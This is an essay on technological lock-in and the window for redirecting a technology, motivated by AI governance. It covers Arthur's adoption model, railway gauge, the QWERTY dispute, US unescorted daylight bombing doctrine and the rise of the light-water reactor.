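# When the window to redirect an AI technology closes

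## What it means for a technology to become locked in

A technology becomes locked in when its users and makers keep to one course because each would lose more than they gained by switching, even if another course would be better for all. Railway gauge, the distance between the two rails, is an example. George Stephenson, engineer of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, set his rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he knew that spacing from a coal tramway near Newcastle. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. According to the economic historian Douglas Puffert in *Path Dependence*, connecting lines copied Stephenson's gauge, and it now covers more than half of the world's railway routes, although most engineers have favoured a broader one. Spain built its railways to its own gauge, which became a growing nuisance as its economy merged with the rest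 of Europe's. When Puffert wrote, converting the Spanish network was estimated to cost $5 billion, and Spain had not done it.

At some point, then, changing the gauge went from something easily ordered on paper to an expense no railway would accept. For any technology whose effects people may later want to change, it would be useful to know when that happens and whether anyone can see it coming. The question is pressing for artificial intelligence because governments and companies are now deciding how armies may use it, what developers must do before they release a model, and whether anyone should slow the training of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI. Older technologies whose outcomes are known, such as bombers, reactors and missiles, offer evidence about how such decisions become hard to reverse. Here, redirecting or steering a technology means changing what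 its makers build, how they build it or how people may use it, with stopping it altogether as the extreme case.

David Collingridge gave the problem its standard form in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, change is easy, but nobody can foresee the effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, the technology has become part of the economy and daily life, and change is slow and expensive. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early effects are hard to foresee because young technologies are still changing, and their effects emerge only as firms turn them into products and deploy them at scale. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that a mistake would show up quickly and cost little to undo. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma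 of control* reexamines Collingridge's dilemma in light of current concerns about who should be accountable for what new technologies do.

Collingridge's dilemma leaves open why the cost of change should rise, and how fast. For that one needs a mechanism.

### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) worked out a model of lock-in in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and a 1989 article in the *Economic Journal* made it famous. In the model, two new technologies, A and B, do the same job and replace the same outmoded technology. People adopt one at a time, each when the old equipment wears out. They cannot wait, so they choose whichever technology gives them the higher return at that moment, and they keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. The crucial assumption is increasing returns, meaning that the more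 people have already chosen a technology, the higher the return to the next person who chooses it, because makers learn from experience and improve the design. The two kinds of adopter arrive in random order, so an observer can treat each arrival as a coin toss.

For someone who prefers A, the payoff from A can be written as *a* + *r* × (earlier adopters of A), and the payoff from B as *b* + *r* × (earlier adopters of B), with *a* larger than *b*. This person chooses B once B's lead in adopters, multiplied by *r*, exceeds *a* − *b*. If each kind of adopter values its favourite 4 more than the other technology, and each earlier adoption adds 0.5 to a technology's payoff, a lead of 8 exactly cancels the preference, and with a larger lead everyone chooses the leader.

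As long as the lead is 8 or below, people follow their own tastes, and the lead moves up or down by one with each coin toss. Eventually one technology leads by 9. From then on, even people who dislike the leading technology choose it, and each choice widens the lead and gives the next person a stronger reason to do the same. Arthur calls this threshold an absorbing barrier because the lead never falls back below it. Starting from a tie, it takes an average of 9 × 9 = 81 adoptions for either technology to gain a lead of 9. The table shows A's lead and the subsidy needed to bring the next adopter to B.

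| Lead of A over B | Chance that A takes the market | Average number of adoptions before lock-in | Subsidy for someone who prefers B | Subsidy for someone who prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 81 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 67% | 72 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 83% | 45 | 0 | 7 |
| 9 | certain | 0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 20 | certain | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| 100 | certain | 0 | 46 | 54 |

When A leads by 20, its popularity is worth 10 to any newcomer. A newcomer who prefers B needs an extra 6 to choose B, and one who prefers A needs an extra 14. The amount needed to redirect newcomers rises with A's lead.

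Each subsidy also achieves less as A's lead grows, so the rising price per person understates the cost of redirecting adoption. At an even start, paying 4 to one person who was about to choose A cuts A's chance of winning from 56% to 44%. At a lead of 20, paying one person to switch has no lasting effect because the next adopter still chooses A. To make the outcome uncertain again, a government would have to pay twelve adopters in a row until the lead fell to 8, at an average total of 87, and A would still win from there seventeen times out of eighteen. From a lead of 100, it would have to pay ninety-two adopters in a row, at a total of about 2,500. The total grows roughly with the square of the lead. Arthur observes that small subsidies fail to bring back the excluded technology, while large ones swing the whole market and drive out the incumbent.

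Lock-in takes longer when people's preferences are strong compared with the feedback. In the figures from Arthur's 1989 article, which Puffert reproduces, adopters value their favourite technology 2 more than the alternative, and each adoption adds only 0.1 to a technology's value. One technology must then lead by more than 20 adoptions before lock-in, which takes 441 adoptions on average, more than five times as many as in the example above.

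Some technologies have increasing returns and others don't. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the good dam sites first, and in such a market adopters move back towards whichever option is behind. If learning eventually stops improving the technologies, so that each one's payoff levels off, both can survive. Where returns do keep increasing, Arthur stresses that an observer who knew everyone's preferences and every payoff could predict that one technology will win, but not which one. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options.

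### What else keeps a course in place

Arthur's adopters are newcomers with no earlier investment, but real decisions about a technology usually fall to people who have already spent money on it. That money is a sunk cost, which no decision can recover, so it should not affect the choice. Suppose a ministry has spent 8 billion on an aircraft, needs 2 billion more to finish it, and expects the finished aircraft to be worth 5 billion. A rival design would cost 4 billion from scratch and be worth 8 billion. Finishing yields a net 3 billion from today onwards and switching yields 4 billion, so the ministry should switch. If the rival cost 6 billion instead, switching would yield only 2 billion, and the ministry should finish its own aircraft because so little remains to be paid. That would be true even if it had received the half-built aircraft for free.

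For this reason, sunk cost alone should not bind a rational decision-maker, even where it seems to. Liebowitz and Margolis, economists sceptical of most claims about lock-in, point out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that a firm sensibly keeps an inferior machine as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one. The firm is comparing future costs, and Puffert calls the resulting persistence trivial because it ends when the machine wears out.

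Switching cost, by contrast, is a future cost and does count. It is the cost to a user of changing from one technology or supplier to another, and it can remain after all the original equipment has been replaced. None of the rolling stock of the 1830s still runs, but each new wagon has to fit the existing track, and each new length of track has to fit the existing wagons. Since railways almost never replace both at once, the gauge stays the same.

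British coal wagons show how such costs combine with the interests of the people who would have to agree to a change. The wagons were small and poorly braked, and collieries owned many of them. Puffert reports the economic historian Scott's estimate that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56% and returned society about 24% on the investment. But no railway could replace the wagons profitably, because the savings would have been small until a large share had changed, and regulation required the railways either to carry the old wagons at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The wagons stayed in use until the state nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War, and were then quickly replaced.

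The collieries' stake in those rules is an example of organizational interest, meaning the budget, standing, autonomy or careers that a body stands to gain or lose by a decision. Such an interest can prevent a change of course even when switching would cost the country as a whole little, provided that the body that would lose has a say. It also explains much of the pull of sunk costs, because an official who cancels a programme makes its past spending a visible waste linked to their name. Armed services have such interests too, and theories of military doctrine (an armed force's official account of how it will fight) give them considerable weight.

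The historian of technology Thomas Hughes described a broader process, which he called technological momentum. He argued that society shapes a technology at first, but the technology increasingly shapes society as it matures, because a large system of trained people, factories, research institutes and laws grows around it. A 1969 article by Hughes examined hydrogenation in Germany, a high-pressure chemical technique that BASF mastered to make ammonia. BASF and its successor IG Farben had the engineers and the plant, and they looked for further uses, including making petrol from coal. The petrol cost too much to compete with imported oil, and in 1933 IG Farben signed an agreement under which the new Nazi government guaranteed its price. This happened because the firm was seeking uses for a capability it already had, not because of sunk costs or customers' switching costs.

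The political theorist Langdon Winner called a similar pattern reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, combines Winner's idea with Arthur's to model people who delegate work to AI systems. In the model, each person gains by delegating, but together they lower the standards of knowledge they all rely on. Hila's argument is theoretical and includes no data on actual users.

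### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

Most of the argument about whether lock-in does real harm has been about typewriters. Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, presented the standard QWERTY keyboard as an example of the kind of process Arthur had modelled. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had rearranged the keys to stop the typebars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. By 1880 the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines. New mechanisms soon removed the jamming problem, and some rival machines used an "Ideal" layout, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

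In David's account, touch typing locked in the QWERTY layout. Touch typing arrived late in the 1880s, and from the start its teachers taught it on Remington's QWERTY machines. Typists then had reason to learn the layout that most offices owned, and offices had reason to buy the layout that most typists knew. David dates the lock-in to the mid-1890s, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option. They could do so cheaply because the new mechanisms worked with any arrangement of keys, whereas retraining typists was expensive. David added that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had found the layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s to be so much faster that retraining paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

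Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) disputed that last claim in *The Fable of the Keys* and concluded that QWERTY is about as good a design as any alternative. In *Typing Errors* (1996), written for Reason magazine, they described searching several national libraries for the Navy study before finding a copy at an organisation that promotes the Dvorak keyboard. The study compared 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak with 18 who took further training on QWERTY, but it scored the two groups differently. It averaged the QWERTY group's first four tests to set their starting speed, which cut their measured improvement by almost half compared with using the first test alone. Dvorak, who held the patent on his keyboard, was then the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and one later investigator, Earle Strong, reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

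Strong's test for the US government's purchasing agency in the mid-1950s had the opposite result. Ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout. When they trained alongside a matched group on QWERTY, the QWERTY group improved faster. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that rival makers had a fair chance. Most offices in the 1880s had no typists yet, and a maker with a faster keyboard could have trained its own typists. Even in the 1930s, converting a typewriter cost only $5.

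The dispute over keyboards is part of a more general argument, in which Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, early choices persist but do no harm. In the second, a choice turns out to be worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known it at the time. Only in the third did people have both the knowledge and a feasible way to do better, and still fail to. They were criticizing another of Arthur's examples, in which technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 0.1 with each further adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first adopter chooses A and everyone follows, but after thirty adoptions B would have been worth more.

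Liebowitz and Margolis reply that somebody who knew those figures would act on them. An owner of B could sell it below cost to early adopters and earn the money back later. Harmful, avoidable lock-in requires people who know enough to choose well but pass up a profit, and adopters who consider only their own next payoff. They think this combination is rare.

The ten-day figure is not credible, and Puffert, who had worked as David's research assistant, accepts that retraining typists would probably never have recovered its cost. He still finds modest support for David's claim that history left the world with a somewhat worse keyboard. The ergonomist Donald Norman puts the shortfall at about 10%, against 2 to 6% in the studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite. Puffert also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's mechanism. They argued that makers could have trained typists,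 but gave no evidence that makers did so in the years when QWERTY won. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, finds that the national variants of the layout were efficient adaptations to local needs, which also weakens the accident story. On balance, the keyboard is good evidence that an early lead can settle a standard, but poor evidence that the result did much damage. The coal wagons are stronger evidence of damage, though even there nobody has shown that changing the law earlier would have been worth the trouble.

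The objection matters for anyone who talks of missed chances to steer a technology, because they assume that a better course existed, that somebody could have known it at the time, and that its benefits would have outweighed its drawbacks. Each assumption has to be established from the record. Many of the regretted choices will turn out to be real mistakes that nobody could have foreseen, which is Liebowitz and Margolis's second degree and the kind Collingridge's dilemma describes. Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy relies on an owner who can profit from sponsoring the better option. When the benefit would go to the public of several countries, as with a smaller arsenal, nobody owns it or can sell it.

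### The window and its four dates

The window is the period in which a given actor can still change a technology's course at a cost the actor would accept. That cost rises over time, and the window closes when it exceeds the most the actor would pay. This limit differs between actors. In the worked example above, an actor willing to spend 100 on reopening the contest can do so until A's lead reaches 21, and one willing to spend 2,500 can do so until it reaches 99. After lock-in every newcomer adds one to the lead, so spending twenty-five times as much extends the window by only 78 adoptions. Power can matter more than money. A state that owned both the railways and the mines could replace the coal wagons at a price it would accept, but no single railway could.

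Whether the window is still open also depends on which change someone wants. When the typewriter industry settled on the QWERTY layout in the 1890s, it was also replacing mechanisms that hid the printing from the typist with ones that left it visible, so the machinery could still change when the keyboard no longer could. Switching does not always get harder over time. Farmers who depend on chemical pesticides find it hard to change to natural predators while their neighbours go on spraying, but pests that develop resistance have sometimes ended that dependence. Besides costing money, switching can lose votes or alliances, or create a risk of falling behind an enemy.

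Four dates make it possible to compare one technology with another. The keyboard serves as a trial.

| Date | What it marks | The QWERTY keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| First commitment | The first funding of the course | 1867, when the promoter James Densmore joined Sholes's partnership |
| First warning | The first documented call to change course | Unclear; the Ideal layout was on sale by the early 1890s, but patents for improvements on QWERTY date from 1909 onwards |
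| Closing | The last point at which someone could take a real alternative without undoing deployed systems | Mid-1890s, on David's account |
| Reversal | Any later change, with its price | None; Strong's test in the 1950s put the price at more than 25 days of retraining per typist |

The date the window closed is the hardest to establish, because nobody announces it and historians who disagree about the alternatives will date it differently. Liebowitz and Margolis would say that the window stayed open for decades and nobody used it. The date of the first warning matters most in answering their objection, since a warning that came before the window closed and named a workable alternative is evidence that the mistake was avoidable.

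A warning can come before the window closes and still be too late, because a decision to steer a technology takes time to take effect. During this lead time, legislatures pass laws, factories retool or negotiators reach terms, while the technology keeps spreading. If the window closes in a technology's tenth year and steering takes three years to work, the decision has to come by the seventh year, and a warning in the eighth is too late.

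## How doctrine fixed a course: American daylight bombing, 1926 to 1944

Railways kept Stephenson's gauge because wagons and track had to fit each other. An armed force can commit itself to a course before it owns the equipment, through what it teaches its officers. Between the world wars, American airmen came to believe that bombers flying in close formation by day could destroy a factory deep inside an enemy country and return without fighter escort. They planned an air force around that belief, which proved wrong over Germany in 1943.

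### What the Tactical School taught

The US Army's flying branch became the Air Corps in 1926. Its staff college, the Air Corps Tactical School, moved from Virginia to Maxwell Field in Alabama in 1931. Hansell taught at the school and later helped plan the bombing of Germany. In *Integrating Strategy, Air Doctrines, and War Plans*, he recalls that the Air Corps had no official doctrine of its own in the early 1930s, so airmen treated the school's teaching as doctrine. The War Department, which ran the Army, never accepted the school's texts, and in 1938 it reminded the commandant that only War Department manuals and regulations counted.

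In the early 1920s the instructors ranked fighters, which the Army called pursuit planes, above every other type because they expected fighters to win control of the air. A 1926 text shifted the emphasis to bombers, which could fly over the opposing armies and attack an enemy's industry. Over the next nine years a small group of officers, including Donald Wilson, Harold George and Kenneth Walker, worked out a method for doing this. Wilson had worked for a railroad and seen that the lack of one lubricating ingredient could stop an entire system, and he reasoned that a whole economy must have similar weak points. In one example, a shortage of a specialised propeller spring, made by a single firm, held up much of American aircraft production. Because the War Department forbade the school to study foreign countries, the instructors looked for weak points in American industry and put electric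 power first, followed by transport, fuel, food and steel.

By 1935 they had a complete set of tactics. Hitting small targets required accurate aim, which required daylight. Daylight exposed the bombers to anti-aircraft guns and enemy fighters, so they would fly high to reduce the danger from the guns and in formation so that their gunners could cover one another against the fighters. The tactics depended on the formation surviving. Hansell lists among the school's five premises that massed bombers could penetrate air defences "without unacceptable losses", and says that the fighter officers protested vigorously against this premise.

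Only a few years earlier, in 1930, the school still taught that bombers facing enemy fighters would need an escort, according to Greer's *The Development of Air Doctrine* (1955). New aircraft changed the instructors' minds. The B-10, an all-metal bomber of 1932, flew at over 200 miles per hour and matched or outran the fighters of the day. Those fighters also had to learn of a raid, take off and climb before they could attack. Radar would later give defenders early warning, but the instructors did not know of it. Greer quotes Hansell's later admission that the doctrine would surely not have evolved had they known of radar in 1935. Greer thinks it more likely that they would have kept strategic bombing and added fighters to it.

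### Why the airmen wanted it to be true

From 1919 most Army airmen wanted a separate service with its own budget and commanders. The official history *The Army Air Arm Between Two Wars, 1919-39* treats the campaign for independence, the bombing doctrine and the search for a heavy bomber as the three main trends of the period. The Army's General Staff saw aircraft as support for the infantry. In 1926 a congressional committee polled its members on a defence department in which air would rank equally with land and sea, with 101 against and one in favour.

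The bombing theory let the airmen argue that they needed their own command because they could win a war by themselves, whereas a force that scouted and strafed for the infantry could reasonably stay under the Army. George asked his students in 1935 whether air power had acquired a strategic objective of its own or was only an auxiliary of the older services. Dispensing with escorts strengthened the airmen's case, because bombers that could fight their own way through could attack the enemy's factories on the first day of a war, without a long battle for control of the air.

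The instructors may well have been sincere. The B-10 was fast, and many airmen abroad also thought bombers unstoppable. But the bomber advocates were much less critical of evidence against fighters than of evidence for them. Henry Arnold, who would command the Army's air forces throughout World War II, ran trials on the Pacific coast in 1933 or 1934 and judged the existing fighters inadequate for interception. Claire Chennault, who headed the school's fighter section, replied with an eight-page rebuttal. Arnold had tested the newest American bomber against the P-26, which was inferior to the latest foreign fighters. Chennault also objected to the warning network and to the tactics Arnold had imposed on the fighters.

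Chennault had his own evidence from Fort Knox in 1933, where even nearly obsolete fighters had found and intercepted the bombers with a fuller network of ground observers. He concluded that bombers flying deep into enemy territory would need friendly escort to prevent heavy losses "if not utter failure". Greer says that the bomber advocates, who then controlled the Air Corps, ignored him. He suspects that Chennault's combative manner and attachment to the tactics of 1918 lost him support.

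### From the classroom to the factory

In 1933 the Air Corps asked manufacturers for a larger bomber than the B-10, and Boeing's four-engined B-17 flew two years later. The school's theory shaped this request only indirectly. The General Staff would not have approved a bomber meant for attacking foreign industry, so officers presented it as a way to defend the coast, and the staff hesitated to buy many. The aircraft also influenced the theory. Laurence Kuter, who had led the school's bomber section, admitted decades later that the B-17's speed had closed the instructors' minds and that they had established a dogma. *The Neglect of Long-Range Escort Development During the Interwar Years (1918–1943)* (Eslinger, 1997), a paper written at the US Air Force's staff college, reports this admission.

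The Air Corps then gave bombers priority for its scarce money. A B-17 cost about $150,000 and a P-36 fighter about $23,000, so each bomber cost as much as six fighters. Air Corps spending rose by some 350% between 1926 and 1939, but its research spending rose by only about 35%. In 1935 the Air Corps Board, an advisory body, recommended an experimental escort fighter on the condition that the work not interfere with other types of aircraft.

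Training followed the same priorities. Fighter instruction at the school reached its low point between 1934 and 1936, and Chennault, in poor health, retired from the Army in 1937. Several bombing instructors moved to the air staff in Washington, where they wrote the August 1941 plan for an air war against Germany. By the end of the war, 261 of the 320 generals in the Army Air Forces, which had succeeded the Air Corps, were graduates of the school. Not all were bomber enthusiasts, since Chennault and other fighter men had also studied and taught there, but all had taken courses that put the bomber first.

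Most instructors also believed that a fighter with a bomber's range would be too heavy to fight well. No such fighter existed, so they planned without one, and because their plans did not need one, few people pressed industry to build it. Each decision based on this belief strengthened it, much as each adopter strengthens the leading technology in Arthur's model.

The neglect extended to a cheap remedy, a spare fuel tank that the pilot could drop before a fight. Army engineers had begun developing these tanks in the 1920s. In February 1939, when the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright proposed testing a 52-gallon tank on a P-36, Arnold, by then chief of the Air Corps, banned such tanks from all combat aircraft for fear of fire.

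Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on doctrine. Eslinger puts tight budgets first and points to the Army's hope that one multi-purpose aircraft could replace several types. That hope led to the XFM-1 Airacuda, a twin-engined fighter with a crew of five that was too slow to be useful. But each Airacuda cost as much as eleven P-36s, so tight budgets cannot explain the choice, and the ban on drop tanks was a safety rule that saved almost no money. Gene Pfeffer, in an article for the Warfare History Network, denies that the lack of escorts came from ignorance or hubris. The engineering doubts deserve some weight, since fighter engines in 1935 were much weaker than those of 1943. But a shortage of money can explain only why the Air Corps had to choose, and its officers chose according to their beliefs about bombers.

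### Schweinfurt and the correction

Arnold began to doubt the unescorted bomber before the United States entered the Second World War, when reports from the Spanish Civil War described heavy losses to fighters. Around 1940 a board of officers ranked an escort fighter fourth among the Air Corps's development needs, and Arnold moved it to first. Much of the effort then went into the wrong kind of aircraft. The war plan of August 1941 called for a large escort aircraft with a crew of several, and in May 1943 the Army tried the YB-40, a B-17 with extra armour and fourteen machine guns, which could not keep up with the bombers it was meant to protect. Arnold had ordered all-out work on drop tanks in February 1942, but progress was slow. In June 1943 he gave General Barney Giles six months to find a fighter that could accompany the bombers from Britain into Germany.

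The Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in England, sent bombers deep into Germany before it had fighters that could escort them all the way. On 17 August 1943 it sent 376 B-17s against the ball-bearing works at Schweinfurt and an aircraft factory at Regensburg. American and British fighters flew 459 sorties in support, but even with drop tanks the American fighters could reach only the western border of Germany, and the Eighth Air Force lost 60 bombers. On 14 October, 291 B-17s went back to Schweinfurt. German fighters and guns shot down 60 of them, and some counts that include aircraft wrecked on their return put the loss at 77. Even at the lower figure, three such raids would have halved the force. The Eighth Air Force stopped sending bombers deep into Germany without fighter cover for the rest of the year.

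The aircraft that let them return, the P-51 Mustang, came from outside the Air Corps's plans. North American Aviation had designed it for Britain, which was rearming after the Munich crisis of 1938. The US Army received two aircraft to test under the contract but at first took little interest. With its original engine the Mustang performed poorly at high altitude, so the British used it for reconnaissance and ground attack. After engineers fitted the Rolls-Royce Merlin engine, which had a supercharger for thin air, the Mustang could outperform German fighters and, with drop tanks, fly more than 1,200 miles. It cost about $54,000, little more than half as much as the P-47, which was already in service.

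By January 1944 P-51 Mustangs were proving themselves as escorts. Between 20 and 25 February the Americans attacked aircraft factories deep in Germany with fighter cover. They still lost 226 heavy bombers, but the Germans lost 262 fighters, and nearly a hundred German pilots were killed. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, later told interrogators that the American offensive would never have succeeded without the long-range escorts. According to Lesher's *The Evolution of Long-Range Escort Doctrine in World War II*, the Army adopted escorted bombing as doctrine once the Mustang had arrived.

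The correction took about seven months from Arnold's ultimatum, nearly two years from his order for drop tanks, and more than ten years from Chennault's exercise at Fort Knox. The seven months understate the lead time, because Britain had ordered the Mustang in 1940, so the airframe, engine and tanks all existed when Giles received the ultimatum. The correction was also possible because escorts added to the force without replacing any of it, so the bombers, crews and airfields could stay as they were, and because combat settled within hours, in numbers nobody could explain away, a question that peacetime exercises had not settled in ten years.

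### Four theories of military change

Political scientists have proposed several explanations of why armed forces change course, and this case supports parts of each. Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that services left to themselves seldom innovate and favour offensive doctrines, which bring them money and independence. In his account, change comes when a foreign threat makes civilian leaders intervene. One of his main examples is Britain, where ministers pressed fighters on an air force that preferred bombers.

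The American airmen behaved much as Posen would expect a service to, but civilian intervention did less to correct them. After Munich, President Roosevelt called for 10,000 more aircraft within two years, but the money did not produce an escort fighter. No enemy bomber could reach the United States, so American politicians lacked the reason British politicians had to take an interest in fighters. The foreign threat did help indirectly, by leading Britain to order the Mustang.

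Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), gave civilians a smaller part. He argued that a service changes in peacetime when respected senior officers adopt a new way of fighting and create a path to command for the young officers who practise it, which takes about a generation. General Mason Patrick, chief of the air arm from 1921 to 1927, fits this description. He was a classmate of General Pershing, who had led the American army in the First World War, and he learned to fly late in his career and argued for a concentrated striking force. Instructors who were lieutenants and captains in the early 1930s were generals by 1943. Rosen's theory accounts well for the rise of the bomber, but these promotions also brought the officers' mistake into the senior ranks. The theory does not account for the quick adoption of the escort fighter, and Rosen treated wartime innovation as a separate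 problem.

Elizabeth Kier argued against Posen in *Imagining War* (1997) that not all services prefer the offensive. In her view, a service's culture limits what its officers can imagine doing, within bounds that politicians set. French generals, for example, could not imagine attacking with conscripts who served only a year. American instructors similarly taught that an air force was offensive by nature, even in defence. National policy confined them to studying American industry, so they spent years choosing targets and gave little thought to an enemy's fighters. But culture cannot explain why the school stopped believing in escorts between 1930 and 1935, when the main change was that bombers became faster.

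Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that states adopt an innovation when they can bear its cost and the disruption to their armed forces. Few states could afford a fleet of four-engined bombers. Escorts were much cheaper and used existing pilots and airfields, so on his theory they should have spread quickly once commanders wanted them, and they did. The theory explains little about why commanders took ten years to want them.

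Posen's account of service interests and Rosen's account of careers together explain most of how the Air Corps became committed to daylight bombing. The reversal owes more to the German fighters, which tested the doctrine in a way that peacetime manoeuvres had not.

### The four dates

The teaching began in 1926, but the first money for precision daylight bombing came in 1933, when the Army ordered the new Norden bombsight in quantity and invited designs for a larger bomber. Chennault warned the Air Corps that same year.

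The window closed at different times for different changes. The Mustang took nearly four years to go from order to escort duty, so at that pace an escort for the first Schweinfurt raid had to be ordered by late 1939. Replacing the heavy bomber as the centre of the force remained practical until about the time of the August 1941 war plan. Liebowitz and Margolis would ask whether anyone could have done better with what they knew. Nobody in 1933 could have built a Mustang, but the Air Corps could have tested drop tanks and run fair exercises at little cost, and so avoided at least part of the mistake.

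| Date | Daylight bombing without escort |
|---|---|
| First commitment | 1933, with the bombsight orders and the request for a larger bomber |
| First warning | 1933, Chennault's conclusion from the Fort Knox exercise |
| Closing | Late 1939 for having escorts ready in time; August 1941 for a force not built around the heavy bomber |
| Reversal | January and February 1944, after the loss of at least 120 bombers in two days' raids and about three months without deep attacks |

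## How procurement fixed a course: the light-water reactor, 1946 to 1967

Military buying can settle a technology for civilians who had no part in the purchase. In the late 1940s the US Navy chose a reactor that was cooled by ordinary water and small enough to fit inside a submarine. Reactors of this type, called light-water reactors, now make up roughly nine-tenths of the world's nuclear generating capacity. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, the economist Robin Cowan (1990) used Arthur's model to argue that an early naval lead had locked power companies into a design that may have been worse than its rivals.

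### Three kinds of reactor

A power reactor splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to make steam for a turbine. Each split releases neutrons, which split other atoms more readily if a substance called the moderator slows them down first. A fluid called the coolant carries the heat away.

Light-water reactors use ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons. Water costs almost nothing and allows a compact core, but it absorbs some of the neutrons, so a special plant has to enrich the fuel by raising its share of easily split uranium. The water also has to stay under high pressure. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but fission products in the fuel keep giving off heat and may melt the core.

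Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and absorbs far fewer neutrons than ordinary water, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium, though the water is expensive. Candu, the Canadian version, holds its fuel in several hundred small pressure tubes instead of one large steel vessel, and operators can replace fuel while the reactor is running.

Gas-graphite reactors use graphite as the moderator and carbon dioxide as the coolant. The early ones ran on natural uranium. The gas cannot boil away, and the graphite warms slowly, which gives operators more time in an accident. But gas carries heat poorly, so the reactor has to be very large for its output and is therefore expensive to build.

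### From the submarine to Shippingport

In 1946 the Navy sent a small team led by Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer, to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn about reactors. According to a history published by the Naval Submarine League, the programme pursued water, liquid sodium and gas as coolants, and dropped gas in 1949. Cowan notes that other studies were unfinished when Rickover settled on water. The choice made sense for a submarine, where space is short and sodium is dangerous because it reacts strongly with water. The Navy put a sodium-cooled reactor in its second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*, but replaced it with a water-cooled one after a few years.

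A power station does not have to fit inside a ship's hull. In February 1951, a defence official suggested that one reactor might serve an aircraft carrier, produce plutonium and generate electricity. Rickover replied that these requirements conflicted, and that a civilian plant would need neither the rugged construction nor the flexibility of a ship's reactor.

In Cowan's account, the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 made American officials anxious to show quickly that the United States also led in peaceful uses of the atom. *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974) traces what happened next through the records of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled American nuclear work. In spring 1953 the Eisenhower administration cancelled Rickover's carrier reactor to save money. It also cancelled the Commission's only other experimental power project, which used sodium and graphite.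 Thomas Murray, a commissioner, proposed rescuing the carrier reactor by turning it into a power station.

The Commission's engineers objected. Stuart McLain, who ran its work on production reactors, wanted to spend a few months comparing designs, since only a larger reactor had any chance of matching the cost of conventional power. Lawrence Hafstad, the head of reactor development, agreed. He expected Rickover to deliver a working reactor sooner than anyone else, but feared it would be a poor example of what nuclear power could cost. On 16 June 1953 the commissioners met without their staff and gave the project to Rickover's group, with instructions to use ordinary water and slightly enriched uranium. An engineer on Hafstad's staff challenged the decision in July, and in August the national laboratories made clear they disliked spending nearly all the money on a design that promised no great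 advance, but the commissioners still refused to reopen the question.

Cowan writes that the Commission wanted more research and was overridden, but according to the records, the commissioners overrode their own staff. Hewlett and Duncan conclude that the decision committed the country, at least for the moment, to "virtually exclusive development of light-water reactor systems".

The plant went up at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, where a local utility, Duquesne Light, supplied the site and the generating equipment. It began producing power at the end of 1957. Cowan reports that engineers considered roughly 100 types of reactor practical in 1955, and only about 12 by 1958. Much of that narrowing was ordinary elimination of weaker designs, but the engineers did it while one design was in use in a full-scale plant and a growing fleet. By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and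 had 33 more under construction.

### The turnkey plants

Even so, light water had no commercial market in 1962. The Commission had helped pay for small prototypes, and when it showed no interest in subsidising bigger ones, utilities stopped ordering. Congress's atomic energy committee then set aside $20 million to help with plants of commercial size (Montgomery and Quirk, *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, 1978). Westinghouse won two such orders at about $180 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $110 to $160 for coal plants.

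In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for $132 per kilowatt with no subsidy from the Commission. The contract was "turnkey", meaning that the supplier designs and builds the whole plant at a fixed price, takes it through licensing and hands it over ready to run. The promised cost of electricity was 60% below the figure the Commission had quoted a year earlier. Westinghouse matched the offer. By mid-1966 the two firms had sold 13 plants this way, or 14 counting a contract with a capped price instead of a fixed one.

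General Electric and Westinghouse both lost heavily on the 13 plants. Utilities reported paying $1.25 billion for them, while a cost model prepared for the Commission estimated that they cost $2.33 billion to build. The difference implies losses of about $610 million for General Electric and $470 million for Westinghouse. Montgomery and Quirk call these figures educated guesses, though executives at the two companies also spoke of losses totaling about $1 billion.

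Montgomery and Quirk doubt the many accounts that treat the turnkey offers as a deliberate loss leader. Westinghouse blamed its overruns largely on labour costs, which rose about 5% a year before 1967 and 30% a year afterwards, when the firms had already stopped offering turnkey terms. General Electric may have expected to lose money on Oyster Creek and break even by the third plant, but nobody planned a loss of $1 billion.

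Whatever the intention, the prices persuaded buyers. The table sets each year's orders against the plants running at the end of it.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors in operation | Their total capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 4 | 5 | 780 |
| 1964 | 0 | 8 | 830 |
| 1965 | 7 | 9 | 902 |
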